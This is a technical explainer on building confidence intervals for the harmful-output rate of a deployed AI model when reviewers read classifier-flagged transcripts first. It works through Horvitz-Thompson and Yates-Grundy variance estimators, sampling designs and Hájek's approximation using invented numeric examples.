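# Confidence intervals for harmful-output rates when reviewers choose transcripts by priority

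## The problem of estimating a harm rate from selectively reviewed transcripts

The harmful-output rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its outputs, over a stated period, that a reviewer would label harmful. Developers of large language models log millions of exchanges with users, and people can read only a small fraction of them, so the rate has to be estimated from a sample. Reviewers label each transcript (one logged exchange) in the sample as harmful or not. An analyst then uses those labels to estimate the rate for the whole log, with a confidence interval to show how far off the estimate may be.

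Estimating a harm rate would be straightforward if reviewers chose transcripts at random, but they usually start with those flagged as suspicious by a classifier, a second model trained to detect harmful outputs. Survey statisticians have studied this kind of unequal selection since the mid-twentieth century. Two of their formulas, the Horvitz-Thompson and Yates-Grundy variance estimators, seem suited to the problem, but how well they fit depends on exactly how transcripts are selected for review.

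### Why reviewers start with the suspicious transcripts

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, points out that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Developers therefore keep reading transcripts after launch, both to detect breaches of usage policy and to learn how prevalent particular harms are. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using classifiers and human reviewers for the first purpose and monitoring harmful traffic for the second.

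Reading the worst-looking transcripts first makes sense for catching breaches. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small trained team that can ban accounts. Meta ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, too many of which were mild or clearly within the rules.

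Random sampling also requires many labels when harm is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give 1 in 1,000 as a typical frequency for violations that a platform's automatic filter has missed. They aim to estimate such a rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% probability. At 1 in 1,000, this would take about 96,000 labels by the usual formula for a random sample.

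In a hypothetical month, a model produces 1,000,000 transcripts. A classifier gives each one a risk score based on how suspicious it looks and flags the 10,000 whose scores pass a threshold. Of the flagged transcripts, 500 are harmful, as are 198 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. The total is 698 harmful transcripts, so the true rate is 0.0698%, or about 70 per 100,000. The developer can pay for 2,000 reviews.

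Suppose the reviewers use all 2,000 reviews on transcripts chosen at random from the 10,000 flagged ones. They should find about 100 harmful transcripts, or 5% of those they read. That is about seventy times the true rate, even though every label is correct. Reviewing the 2,000 highest-scoring transcripts instead would probably widen the gap.

The 5% is a good estimate of the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not of the harm rate. Meta distinguishes the two in its reporting and defines precision as the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. A good classifier can still have low precision if harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

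There is some evidence that a biased sample is unreliable even for showing whether harm is rising or falling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of user turns from real ChatGPT traffic, had an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after launch. They compared these forecasts with ones based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused failures before. Among categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample gave the right direction of change in 12 cases out of 13, while the hand-picked prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve. The comparison covers few cases and concerns test prompts rather than a review queue, but both sets came from real traffic and differed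 mainly in how people had chosen them.

### What the rate counts

The target is a plain fraction. Let N be the number of transcripts in the period, and let y_i be 1 if reviewers would label transcript i harmful and 0 if they would not. Then

harmful-output rate = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N) / N.

The definition uses "would" because most of the labels in that sum belong to transcripts nobody has read. It also makes the target rate depend on the reviewers' judgement, good or bad. The clinicians who rated mental-health responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Using a language model as the labeller makes far larger samples practical, as Williams and colleagues did with about 1.3 million conversations, but the model's mistakes then enter the rate. When harm is rare, false positives are the main problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted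 Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of all positive labels are false. A sampling interval accounts for the unread transcripts but not for these labelling errors.

The denominator also needs to be defined carefully. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, among others, and they say their rates best represent the remaining conversations. A valid interval for November transcripts from consumer accounts without attachments may not contain the rate for all November transcripts.

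Counting users or messages instead of transcripts can change the estimated harm rate considerably. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure users' distress rather than the model's replies, but the same arithmetic would apply to harmful outputs. A user who sends fifty messages needs only one qualifying message to be counted. The user rate also rises as the period gets longer because each user has more chances to qualify, but a longer period does not in itself raise the message rate. If a few heavy users accounted for most of the harm, the user rate would be lower relative to the message rate.

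Platforms that show one item to many people usually count impressions, meaning individual views. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of views that were of violating content. Dobi and colleagues express this as the sum of C_j·Y_j divided by the sum of C_j, where C_j is the number of impressions of item j and Y_j is its label. One violating image that 10,000 people see therefore counts as much as 10,000 violating images with one viewer each. Counting views rather than items makes little difference for private chats, because each reply usually has a single reader, but it matters when people share outputs widely.

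### Chances of selection

To correct for the reading order, an analyst has to know how likely each transcript was to be read. The terms for this come from survey sampling, and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A log of three transcripts, A, B and C, can illustrate them. A looks the most suspicious, and the reviewer has time to read two.

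A *sampling design* assigns each possible set of transcripts a probability of being the set reviewed. In one design for the small log, the reviewed set is A and B with probability 0.5, A and C with probability 0.3, and B and C with probability 0.2.

The *inclusion probability* of transcript i, written π_i, is the chance, before selection, that i will be reviewed. Transcript A belongs to two of the three pairs, which have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, so π_A = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Similarly, π_B = 0.7 and π_C = 0.5. The three add up to 2, the number of transcripts reviewed. In general, inclusion probabilities add up to the expected number of transcripts reviewed.

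The *joint inclusion probability*, π_ij, is the chance that reviewers read both transcript i and transcript j. Here π_AB = 0.5, which is lower than the product of the individual probabilities, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because the two selections aren't independent. Reviewers read only two transcripts, so reading A leaves only one place for B or any other transcript. The variance formulas of survey sampling use these joint probabilities.

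The *draw probability*, p_i, is the chance of picking transcript i on a single draw. Suppose a reviewer draws twice from the small log, putting the first transcript back before the second draw, with chances of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C on each draw. Then p_A = 0.5, but π_A, the chance that A turns up at least once, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Using p_i in a formula that needs π_i is an easy mistake and gives a wrong result.

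The tutorial *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (Ghojogh, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2020) describes the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which uses inclusion probabilities to weight the reviewed transcripts. It divides each reviewed label by the transcript's inclusion probability and adds up the results. A harmful transcript with a one-in-ten chance of review therefore counts as ten, representing itself and nine like it that nobody read. Dividing the total by N gives the estimated harm rate.

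Four methods of selecting transcripts are common. *Simple random sampling* gives every set of n transcripts from a log of N the same chance of selection, so each transcript's inclusion probability is n/N. For 2,000 reviews in the invented month, that is 0.2%. *Stratified sampling* divides the log into groups, called strata, and takes a simple random sample from each. With 1,000 reviews for each group, a flagged transcript would have a 10% chance of review and an unflagged one about 0.1%. Wei and colleagues tested strata built from a classifier's scores on a set of online comments, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best arrangement saved up to half the labelling that a simple random sample would need.

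*With-replacement sampling* draws each transcript separately from the full log, so the same transcript can come up twice. *Poisson sampling* flips a separate weighted coin for each transcript, which is easy to run but leaves the number of reviews to chance. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports using Poisson sampling for a human check of an AI critic's assessments of 4,879 documents. The design targeted 80 short documents and 20 long ones, and selected 78 and 25. Three extra documents add little work, but a design that averages 2,000 reviews could easily run 40 or 50 over, which would take extra reviewer time.

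### Fixed labels and random selection

*Coverage* is the fraction of repeated selections in which the interval contains the true rate. If the developer reran the selection 1,000 times on the same month's log, a valid 95% method would give intervals that contain the true rate, 0.0698%, in at least about 950 of the reruns.

In those reruns, the log stays fixed, with the same 698 harmful transcripts, and only the set that reviewers read varies. This is the *design-based* view. *Big Data and model-based survey sampling* (2020) explains that in this view selection is the only source of randomness, and the analyst needs no model of how the labels came about. The alternative, the *super-population* view, treats the month's transcripts as draws from a wider population, such as everything the model might have produced for similar users. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification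 and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, trace both the distinction and its names to survey sampling.

The two views differ most clearly when reviewers read all 1,000,000 transcripts. On the design-based view, the rate is then 0.0698%, with no uncertainty. On the wider-population view, another month of the same process would have produced a slightly different rate, so a standard error of about 0.0026 percentage points remains if transcripts are independent draws. Which view fits depends on the question. The design-based view fits the question of how much harm the model did in November, which concerns a fixed log. A forecast for December, or for the next model, needs the wider population and some assumption that links it to the data.

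For a small review, the two views often give intervals of nearly the same width. Skalnes and Oberst split the variance into one part from the selection and another from the wider population. Their large-sample formula weights the wider-population part by n/N, which is 0.002 in the invented month. That part is also the same under every selection method they compare, so it does not affect the choice between them.

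*Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) calls design-based validity the more demanding standard because coverage has to hold for each fixed population, whereas the super-population standard lets an analyst average over populations that a model describes. A method could have good coverage on average across the months a model describes but poor coverage for the actual month, for example because unflagged harm was unusually scarce that month. The design-based standard is therefore the natural one for a developer who wants the harm rate in one month's log. An analyst who models the labels can ignore how transcripts were selected only if the selection carries no information about the labels beyond what the model already includes. Reviewers who read flagged transcripts first choose them because they are more likely to be harmful, so the model would at least have to take the risk score into account.

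### Strict, randomised and adaptive review

"Flagged-first review" covers practices that look alike from the reviewer's chair and differ a great deal in the probabilities behind them.

In *strict* review, people work through the flagged transcripts and never reach the unflagged ones. This would happen by default in the invented month, which has 10,000 flags but only 2,000 reviews. The 990,000 unflagged transcripts would then have an inclusion probability of zero, and their 198 harmful cases could not enter the estimate. OpenAI's process for threats against other people works this way, sending a conversation to the specialist team only after the company has detected something, which is reasonable for an emergency service.

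*Randomised* review gives transcripts with higher risk scores a greater chance of review, but every transcript keeps some chance. Pinterest's system does this. In the production settings that Dobi and colleagues describe, each item's weight is its impressions multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small positive constant. Its draw probability is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. The constant keeps that probability above zero for any item that someone has viewed, and items without a score get a stand-in value so that they can still be drawn. Because the score never serves as a label, a poor classifier wastes reviews and widens the interval but doesn't push the estimate up or down.

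Review is *adaptive* when the labels assigned so far change the remaining transcripts' chances of being selected. For example, a team reviews adaptively if it finds three harmful transcripts about the same drug and then pulls up everything similar. Wei and colleagues' pilot method is also adaptive, because it labels a few items in each stratum and then devotes the remaining effort to the strata where the labels vary most. At Meta, every reviewer's decision becomes training data for the technology that helps rank later content. Whether such feedback makes a given month's review adaptive depends on when the retraining happens. If the developer retrains the classifier on October's labels and then freezes it, November's selection chances are fixed before November's review begins, so that review is not adaptive. Retraining the classifier every night during November would make the review adaptive.

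Adaptive review can exclude unflagged transcripts or give each of them some chance of being read, so it overlaps with both of the other practices. It adds a further difficulty because the chance of reading a transcript late in the month depends on what reviewers found earlier. The developer can't specify the inclusion probabilities in advance without already knowing the labels that the review is meant to produce.

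## The survey-sampling view: known joint probabilities are enough

Survey statisticians have long known how to estimate a harm rate when some transcripts are more likely to be reviewed than others. Software must pick the transcripts at random, and the developer must know each transcript's chance of selection and the chance that any two are both selected. The reviewers' labels then give unbiased estimates of the harm rate and of the variance of that estimate, meaning that both are right on average over repeated selections. This holds even when the chances heavily favour flagged transcripts.

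Henderson (2006), in *Estimating the Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, traces the history of this answer. Hansen and Hurwitz introduced selection with unequal probabilities in 1943, but only for draws with replacement. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, extended this to selection without replacement. They provided the estimator now named after them, its variance, and a way to estimate that variance from the sample. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) also credits Narain, who published on the estimator in 1951. In 1953, Sen proposed a second variance estimator for samples of fixed size, and Yates and Grundy (1953) independently proposed it in *Selection without replacement from within strata with probability proportional to size*.

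Rao (1961), in *Sampling procedures involving unequal probability selection*, gives the typical example of estimating total corn production by sampling farms with chances proportional to their acreage, because large farms tend to grow more corn. For transcripts, a risk score can be used in place of acreage. Household and farm surveys lose people who refuse to answer or aren't at home, so the actual chances of selection differ slightly from the planned ones. A transcript log has no such losses, provided that reviewers finish every transcript the software picks.

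### Why the estimate is right on average

Let T be the number of harmful transcripts in the log, so that the harm rate is T/N. For each transcript, let I_i be 1 if reviewers read transcript i and 0 if they don't. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* uses these indicators to write the Horvitz-Thompson estimator as a sum over the whole log:

estimated T = I_1·y_1/π_1 + I_2·y_2/π_2 + … + I_N·y_N/π_N.

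Unreviewed transcripts contribute zero, so this equals the sum over reviewed transcripts. Only the indicators change between reruns of the selection.

The indicator for transcript i equals 1 with probability π_i, so its average over repeated selections is π_i. The term for transcript i therefore averages π_i·y_i/π_i = y_i. These averages add up to y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N, which is T.

That last step is valid even when the random quantities depend on each other, so the averages still add when reading one transcript uses up the time for another. The proof requires every π_i to be above zero, so it does not cover strict flagged-first review, which gives some transcripts no chance of being read.

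### The variance, without independence

The variance of a sum is the sum of its terms' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. Covariance measures how much two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Aronow and Samii set out the two ingredients needed here in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*.

The first is the variance of a single indicator. Since I_i is always 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is π_i − π_i² = π_i(1 − π_i). The second is the covariance of two indicators. The product I_i·I_j equals 1 only when reviewers read both transcripts, so its average is the joint inclusion probability π_ij, and the covariance is π_ij − π_iπ_j. Multiplying each piece by the fixed factors y_i/π_i and y_j/π_j gives the variance of the estimated total:

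V = Σ y_i²(1 − π_i)/π_i + ΣΣ y_i y_j(π_ij − π_iπ_j)/(π_iπ_j).

The single sum covers every transcript in the log. The double sum covers every ordered pair of different transcripts, so it counts A with C and C with A separately.

This derivation does not assume that selections are independent. If they were, π_ij would equal π_iπ_j for every pair and the double sum would vanish. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) kept the double sum because, in selection without replacement, choosing one transcript usually lowers the chance of choosing another. An analyst who drops it is assuming independence.

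The formula also requires surprisingly little information about the design. A log of N transcripts has 2^N possible reviewed sets, and a complete description of the design would give a probability to each. But as Skalnes and Oberst note, the variance depends only on the single and joint (pairwise) inclusion probabilities. Once these are fixed, dependence among three or more transcripts doesn't change the variance, however complicated it is.

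### Estimating the variance from what reviewers read

V contains the labels of unread transcripts, so nobody can calculate it directly. Horvitz and Thompson's solution was to repeat their trick. Just as dividing a label by π_i makes up for unread transcripts, dividing a pair's term by π_ij makes up for unread pairs:

v_HT = Σ y_i²(1 − π_i)/π_i² + ΣΣ [(π_ij − π_iπ_j)/π_ij]·(y_i/π_i)(y_j/π_j),

where both sums now cover reviewed transcripts only. Each pair's term appears with probability π_ij, so its average is the matching term of V.

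Aronow and Samii call a design *measurable* if every π_i and every π_ij is known and positive. If reviewers could never read both transcripts in a pair, that pair's term in V would have no counterpart in any sample. The number of reviews may be fixed or random.

Yates and Grundy's estimator requires a fixed number as well. If reviewers always read exactly n transcripts, then for any transcript i,

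Σ_j (π_ij − π_iπ_j) = 0,

where j runs over the whole log and π_ii means π_i. The reason is that Σ_j π_ij is the average of I_i times the number of transcripts read. With that number fixed at n, the average is nπ_i. The inclusion probabilities also add up to n, so Σ_j π_iπ_j is nπ_i too, and the difference is zero.

This identity allows V to be written in terms of differences between pairs:

V = Σ_{i<j} (π_iπ_j − π_ij)(y_i/π_i − y_j/π_j)².

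Expanding the squares recovers the earlier formula, minus (y_i/π_i)² times the zero sum for each transcript. Dividing each pair's term by π_ij and keeping only reviewed pairs then gives the Yates-Grundy estimator:

v_YG = Σ_{i<j} [(π_iπ_j − π_ij)/π_ij]·(y_i/π_i − y_j/π_j)².

To get a 95% interval for the harm rate, the analyst divides the estimated total by N, then adds and subtracts 1.96·√v/N, where v is either variance estimate. The factor of 1.96 is appropriate when the estimates are roughly normally distributed. Even if v is unbiased, coverage may not be 95%, especially when harm is rare.

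The calculation is practical even for a large log because it uses only pairs in which both transcripts were reviewed. A log of a million transcripts has about 500 billion pairs, but 2,000 reviews produce only 1,999,000. Horvitz and Thompson's version needs fewer still, because a pair contributes only if both its labels are 1. If 50 of the 2,000 transcripts are harmful, that leaves 1,225 pairs.

Finding the value of each π_ij used to be the harder problem. Rao complained in 1961 that most of the literature dealt almost exclusively with samples of two, because the selection probabilities became unwieldy for anything larger. Some unequal-probability designs no longer have this problem. One is *conditional Poisson sampling*, which repeats a round of weighted coin flips until it selects exactly the planned number. Henderson cites algorithms, the earliest from 1994, that compute its exact joint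 probabilities.

### Four transcripts and two reviews

In a small example, a log has four transcripts, A, B, C and D. The classifier flags A and B, but the harmful transcripts are A and C. Reviewers read two of the four. The software selects A and B together with probability 0.62, C and D with probability 0.02, and each of the other four pairs with probability 0.09. Each transcript's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs that contain it, so π_A = π_B = 0.8 and π_C = π_D = 0.2.

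If reviewers read A, it adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the estimated total. If they read C, it adds 1/0.2 = 5. B and D add nothing because they are harmless. The table shows the estimated total and both variance estimates for each set of transcripts reviewers could read.

| Reviewed | Probability | Estimated total | Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate | Yates-Grundy variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
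| A, B | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| A, C | 0.09 | 6.25 | 10.59 | 10.94 |
| A, D | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| B, C | 0.09 | 5 | 20 | 19.44 |
| B, D | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 0.02 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Weighted average | | 2 | 3.375 | 3.375 |

The estimated totals average 2, the true number of harmful transcripts, although no single selection gives that answer. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Three groups of samples contribute to the average square: those with a total of 1.25 (combined probability 0.71), 6.25 (0.09) and 5 (0.11). The calculation is

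0.71 × 1.25² + 0.09 × 6.25² + 0.11 × 5² − 2² = 7.375 − 4 = 3.375.

In the Horvitz-Thompson formula, A contributes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to the single sum and C contributes 0.8/0.2 = 4. The double sum includes only the pair A and C, counted twice, so it contributes 2 × (0.09 − 0.16)/0.16 = −0.875. The total is 4.25 − 0.875 = 3.375, as expected.

The Yates-Grundy form gives the same figure. Its terms are 0.02 × 1.25² ≈ 0.031 for A and B, 0.07 × 3.75² ≈ 0.984 for A and C, 0.07 × 1.25² ≈ 0.109 for A and D, 0.07 × 5² = 1.75 for B and C, zero for B and D, and 0.02 × 5² = 0.5 for C and D. Before rounding, they add up to 3.375.

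The independence formula includes only the single sum and gives 4.25, which is 26% too high. The error is on the cautious side here because selecting one of the harmful transcripts, A or C, makes selecting the other less likely. But suppose the software tends to select A with C and B with D, perhaps because each pair comes from one user. It selects A and B together with probability 0.61, A and C with 0.18, B and D with 0.18, and each remaining pair with 0.01. The true variance is now 4.50, so the independence formula is too low. The four inclusion probabilities are still 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so an analyst who knows only those can't tell whether the formula is too high or too low.

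The original design is unbiased but inefficient. A simple random sample of two from the same log would have a variance of only 1.33, because the flags here carry no information about harm and the unequal weights just add noise. Unequal selection chances can lower the variance when they follow the quantity of interest. Senapati, Sahoo and Mishra (2006), in *On a Scheme of Sampling of Two Units With Inclusion Probability*, compared designs for selecting two units from an artificial population of five. Their unequal-probability design had a variance of 12,318, against 32,465 for simple random sampling.

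The variance estimates in the table vary widely from one selection to the next. In 71% of selections the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 0.31, less than a tenth of the true variance, and occasional values of 20 raise the average. Over repeated selections, the standard deviation is about 6.5 for the Horvitz-Thompson estimate and about 6.8 for the Yates-Grundy estimate.

This order is slightly surprising, because Yates and Grundy called the earlier Horvitz-Thompson variance estimator inefficient, and Henderson calls it severely so for samples of fixed size. Their criticism is strongest for data like corn and acreage, where y_i/π_i is nearly the same for every unit. With a fixed sample size, every possible sample then gives nearly the same estimated total, so the true variance is close to zero. The Yates-Grundy variance estimate is also close to zero because it is built from differences between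 those ratios, but the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate may not be.

The ratio of a transcript's harm label to its selection probability is zero for a harmless transcript and at least 1 for a harmful one, so the main advantage of the Yates-Grundy estimator probably matters less for harm rates than for corn. Neither estimator is better in general. *On Estimation of Variance in Unequal Probability Sampling* (Biyani, 1979) cites a 1965 proof by Godambe and Joshi that no other unbiased estimator improves on Horvitz and Thompson's variance estimator for every possible set of data. For some designs with more than two selections, Biyani had found unbiased, non-negative estimators that do improve on Yates-Grundy in this sense.

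### A random number of reviews

Now suppose the software uses Poisson sampling on the four transcripts, with the same chances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Reviewers may then read any number of transcripts from zero to four. Selections are independent, so π_ij = π_iπ_j for every pair, and the true variance really is 4.25.

The Yates-Grundy estimator multiplies every squared difference by π_iπ_j − π_ij, which is zero for every pair under Poisson sampling. The variance estimate is therefore zero whatever the reviewers find, and the confidence interval has no width. The human check of an AI critic's assessments used Poisson sampling, so it would have had this problem if its analysts had used Yates-Grundy.

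It may seem odd that an estimator designed for dependent selections should fail when they are independent. The cause is the identity behind it. When the number of reviews is random, Σ_j (π_ij − π_iπ_j) is the covariance between I_i and the number of reviews, which need not be zero. The Yates-Grundy estimator is then right on average not for V but for

V − Σ (y_i/π_i)² × Cov(I_i, number of reviews).

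Under Poisson sampling the covariance is π_i(1 − π_i), and the subtraction removes all of V. A milder version of this problem could occur in an ordinary review team. If the number of reviews varies with staffing, each transcript tends to have a better chance of being reviewed when more reviewers are working. The covariances are then positive, and the Yates-Grundy estimate is too low on average.

Horvitz and Thompson's variance estimator, by contrast, is usually unbiased for samples of random size, as Brewer and Donadio (2003) note in *The High Entropy Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*. Under Poisson sampling, its double sum disappears, leaving the sum of y_i²(1 − π_i)/π_i² over reviewed transcripts. Kott (2006), in *Delete a Group Variance Estimation for the General Regression Estimator*, gives this as the standard unbiased estimator for that design. It uses only single inclusion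 probabilities, which is correct here because the software selects each transcript independently.

### Negative and impossible variance estimates

Both variance estimators can give negative values, even though a true variance can't be negative. In the four-transcript log, suppose D is also harmful and reviewers happen to read C and D. Under the original design, the single sum in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is 20 + 20 = 40, and the double sum is 2 × (0.02 − 0.04)/0.02 × 5 × 5 = −50. The estimate is therefore −10, while the true variance with these labels is 5.5.

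With harm labels, the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate can be negative only if the sample contains at least two harmful transcripts, since one alone contributes a positive amount. If reviewers find exactly two, each with inclusion probability π, the estimate is negative when their joint inclusion probability π_ij is less than π²/(2 − π). C and D have a joint probability of 0.02, which is below their threshold of about 0.022. When π is small, the threshold is roughly half the joint probability that independence would give.

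Biyani writes that the estimator can take negative values for almost all designs. In a companion report, *On Inadmissibility of Variance Estimators In Unequal Probability Sampling* (1979), he shows that it is guaranteed to be nonnegative only where it coincides with the Yates-Grundy estimator. His argument allows the data to be any numbers. Restricting labels to 0 and 1 leaves fewer ways to get a negative estimate, but the estimate can still be negative, as C and D show.

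The Yates-Grundy estimate can't be negative if π_ij is no larger than π_iπ_j for every pair, because every term in it is a squared difference multiplied by (π_iπ_j − π_ij)/π_ij. Greene and Dasgupta (2026), in *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods*, still give this guarantee as the reason to prefer Yates-Grundy for fixed-size designs. Rao lists two procedures for which earlier authors had proved that the guarantee holds. One picks the first unit with weighted chances and the rest completely at random. The other makes two weighted draws in succession without replacement.

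The original four-transcript design meets the condition because 0.62 is below 0.64, 0.09 is below 0.16 and 0.02 is below 0.04. The alternative design that tends to select A with C violates it because 0.18 is above 0.16. When reviewers read A and C under that design, the Yates-Grundy estimate is −0.02/0.18 × 3.75², or about −1.56. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a nonnegative estimate, since in a larger sample the positive terms may outweigh a few negative ones.

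The same design illustrates Brewer and Donadio's warning about joint probabilities that are positive but very small. Reviewers read B and C together only 1% of the time, and when they do, the Yates-Grundy estimate jumps to 375, compared with a true variance of 4.50.

An analyst can't take the square root of a negative variance estimate. Replacing it with zero gives an interval of zero width and pushes the average variance estimate above the true variance. Even a positive estimate can be a value that the true variance could not have, as Biyani showed with a three-unit example. The original four-transcript design has the same flaw. If reviewers read A and B and find that only A is harmful, the true variance must be at least 0.25 whatever the labels of C and D, yet the Yates-Grundy estimate is 0.05. This happens in 62% of selections.

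Stratified review avoids negative variance estimates. Biyani notes that under simple random sampling, and under stratified sampling with a simple random sample in each stratum, the two estimators reduce to the same formula, which is never negative. For a stratum of N_g transcripts with n_g reviews, the formula gives N_g²(1 − n_g/N_g)s_g²/n_g, where s_g² is the sample variance of the stratum's labels. The analyst adds these up across strata.

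In the invented month, this is the design that gives 1,000 reviews to each group. The pair probabilities can be calculated without special software. The probability that two given flagged transcripts are both reviewed is (1,000/10,000) × (999/9,999), and the calculation for two unflagged transcripts follows the same pattern. For one of each, it is the product of their individual probabilities. All these probabilities are positive, and the number of reviews is fixed.

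With the month's true labels, V is about 200,000, so the estimated total has a standard error of about 447, compared with a true total of 698. For the harm rate, the standard error is 0.045 percentage points, compared with a true rate of 0.0698%. Unflagged transcripts account for 98% of the variance because each harmful one that reviewers find there counts as 990 in the estimate. Moving reviews from the flagged group to the unflagged group would therefore narrow the interval, but reviewers would catch fewer harmful transcripts.

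## The approximation view: joint probabilities can be avoided

The exact variance estimators need a joint probability for every pair of transcripts that reviewers read, and many selection rules have no practical formula for it. A sample of 2,000 contains only about two million of the invented month's 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, but computing the joint probability for even one of them can involve the whole log.

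Some survey statisticians reply that the developer can skip this step if the software selects a fixed number of transcripts in a well-randomised way, because the single inclusion probabilities are then enough for a good variance estimate. A selection rule is well randomised if it spreads its probability over many sets of transcripts without favouring particular combinations. Statisticians measure this by *entropy*, the sum of −p·log p over all possible sets, where p is a set's chance of selection.

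### Conditional Poisson sampling

Conditional Poisson sampling has the highest entropy of any rule with a fixed number of reviews and given inclusion probabilities, so most research on the approximations starts there. Henderson describes the procedure.

The developer chooses a target inclusion probability for each transcript, usually n times its risk score divided by the sum of all scores. If this gives a transcript a probability above 1, reviewers always read it, and the developer repeats the calculation for the rest with one fewer review. The software then converts the targets into coin probabilities and flips one coin per transcript. If exactly n coins land heads, their transcripts are the sample. Otherwise, the software flips every coin again.

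The conversion is necessary because throwing away rounds changes the inclusion probabilities. In the four-transcript log, the targets are 0.8 for A and B and 0.2 for C and D. Coins with heads probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28 produce these targets, and about 44% of rounds give exactly two heads. Coins set to 0.8 and 0.2 would instead produce inclusion probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. To find the right coins, the software starts with the targets, calculates the inclusion probabilities they would produce, adjusts each coin by the difference and repeats until the inclusion probabilities match the targets.

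For a large log, the coin probabilities are very close to the target probabilities, but a round is less likely to select exactly the required number of transcripts. With a 10% chance for each flagged transcript in the invented month and about 0.1% for each unflagged one, the software would need about 109 rounds on average. A faster method goes through the log once, because the chance of selecting the next transcript depends only on how many the software has already selected. Skalnes and Oberst used this method to select 1,000 records from 190,046. Setup took about 17 seconds, and each draw took 11 milliseconds. The method stores a table with nN entries, which would take about 16 gigabytes for the invented month. Skalnes and Oberst estimate 800 gigabytes for 10,000 selections from 10 million records.

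This rule avoids two problems with the exact estimators. Every set of n transcripts can be selected, so every joint probability is positive. Henderson also cites a 1994 proof that π_ij is never larger than π_iπ_j, which guarantees that the Yates-Grundy estimate isn't negative.

The joint probabilities are not out of reach here either. The standard recursion for all of them takes on the order of nN² steps, or 2 × 10¹⁵ for the invented month. But Henderson also gives a shortcut from Aires (1999) for a single pair. If o_i is the odds of heads for transcript i's coin, then

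π_ij = (o_i π_j − o_j π_i)/(o_i − o_j)

whenever the two odds differ. For A and C, this gives 0.093. When the odds are equal, the joint probability follows from the rule that transcript i's joint probabilities with all the others add up to (n − 1)π_i. For conditional Poisson sampling, then, the approximations are mainly a convenience. They matter more for rules without such a shortcut.

### Hájek's approximation

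Jaroslav Hájek published the main approximation in 1964. Under ordinary Poisson sampling, the number of reviews varies, and the estimated number of harmful transcripts tends to rise with it, since an extra review can only add to the total. Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the number of reviews, so Hájek's approximation treats it as ordinary Poisson sampling with that part of the variance removed.

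How much it takes away depends on three quantities under Poisson sampling. The variance of the estimated total is Σ y_i²(1 − π_i)/π_i, its covariance with the number of reviews is Σ y_i(1 − π_i), and the variance of the number of reviews is

d = Σ π_i(1 − π_i).

If the estimated total and the number of reviews are roughly jointly normal, fixing the number of reviews lowers the variance by the covariance squared, divided by d. After some rearranging, what remains is

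V_Hájek = Σ [(1 − π_i)/π_i]·(y_i − π_iβ)², where β = Σ y_i(1 − π_i)/Σ π_i(1 − π_i).

Every sum runs over single transcripts. The same formula comes from putting Hájek's approximate joint probabilities,

π_ij ≈ π_iπ_j[1 − (1 − π_i)(1 − π_j)/d],

into the Yates-Grundy form of the variance.

The approximation requires a large d because a sum of coin flips is close to normal only if many flips are uncertain. A coin that almost always lands the same way adds almost nothing to d. Skalnes and Oberst point out that d can't exceed either the number of transcripts read or the number left unread, so both numbers must be large. In the invented month, with the chances given above, d is about 1,899.

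In the four-transcript log, d is only 0.64. The harmful transcripts are A and C, so β = (0.2 + 0.8)/0.64 = 1.5625. The four terms of Hájek's variance are about 0.016 for A, 0.391 for B, 1.891 for C and 0.391 for D, and they add up to 2.69. The exact variance is 3.375, so the approximation is 20% too low. The table compares rules that all have the same single probabilities.

| Rule or formula | π_AB | π_AC | π_CD | Variance |
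|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 3.375 |
| Conditional Poisson sampling | 0.614 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 3.41 |
| Design that favours A with C | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Hájek's approximation | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.69 |

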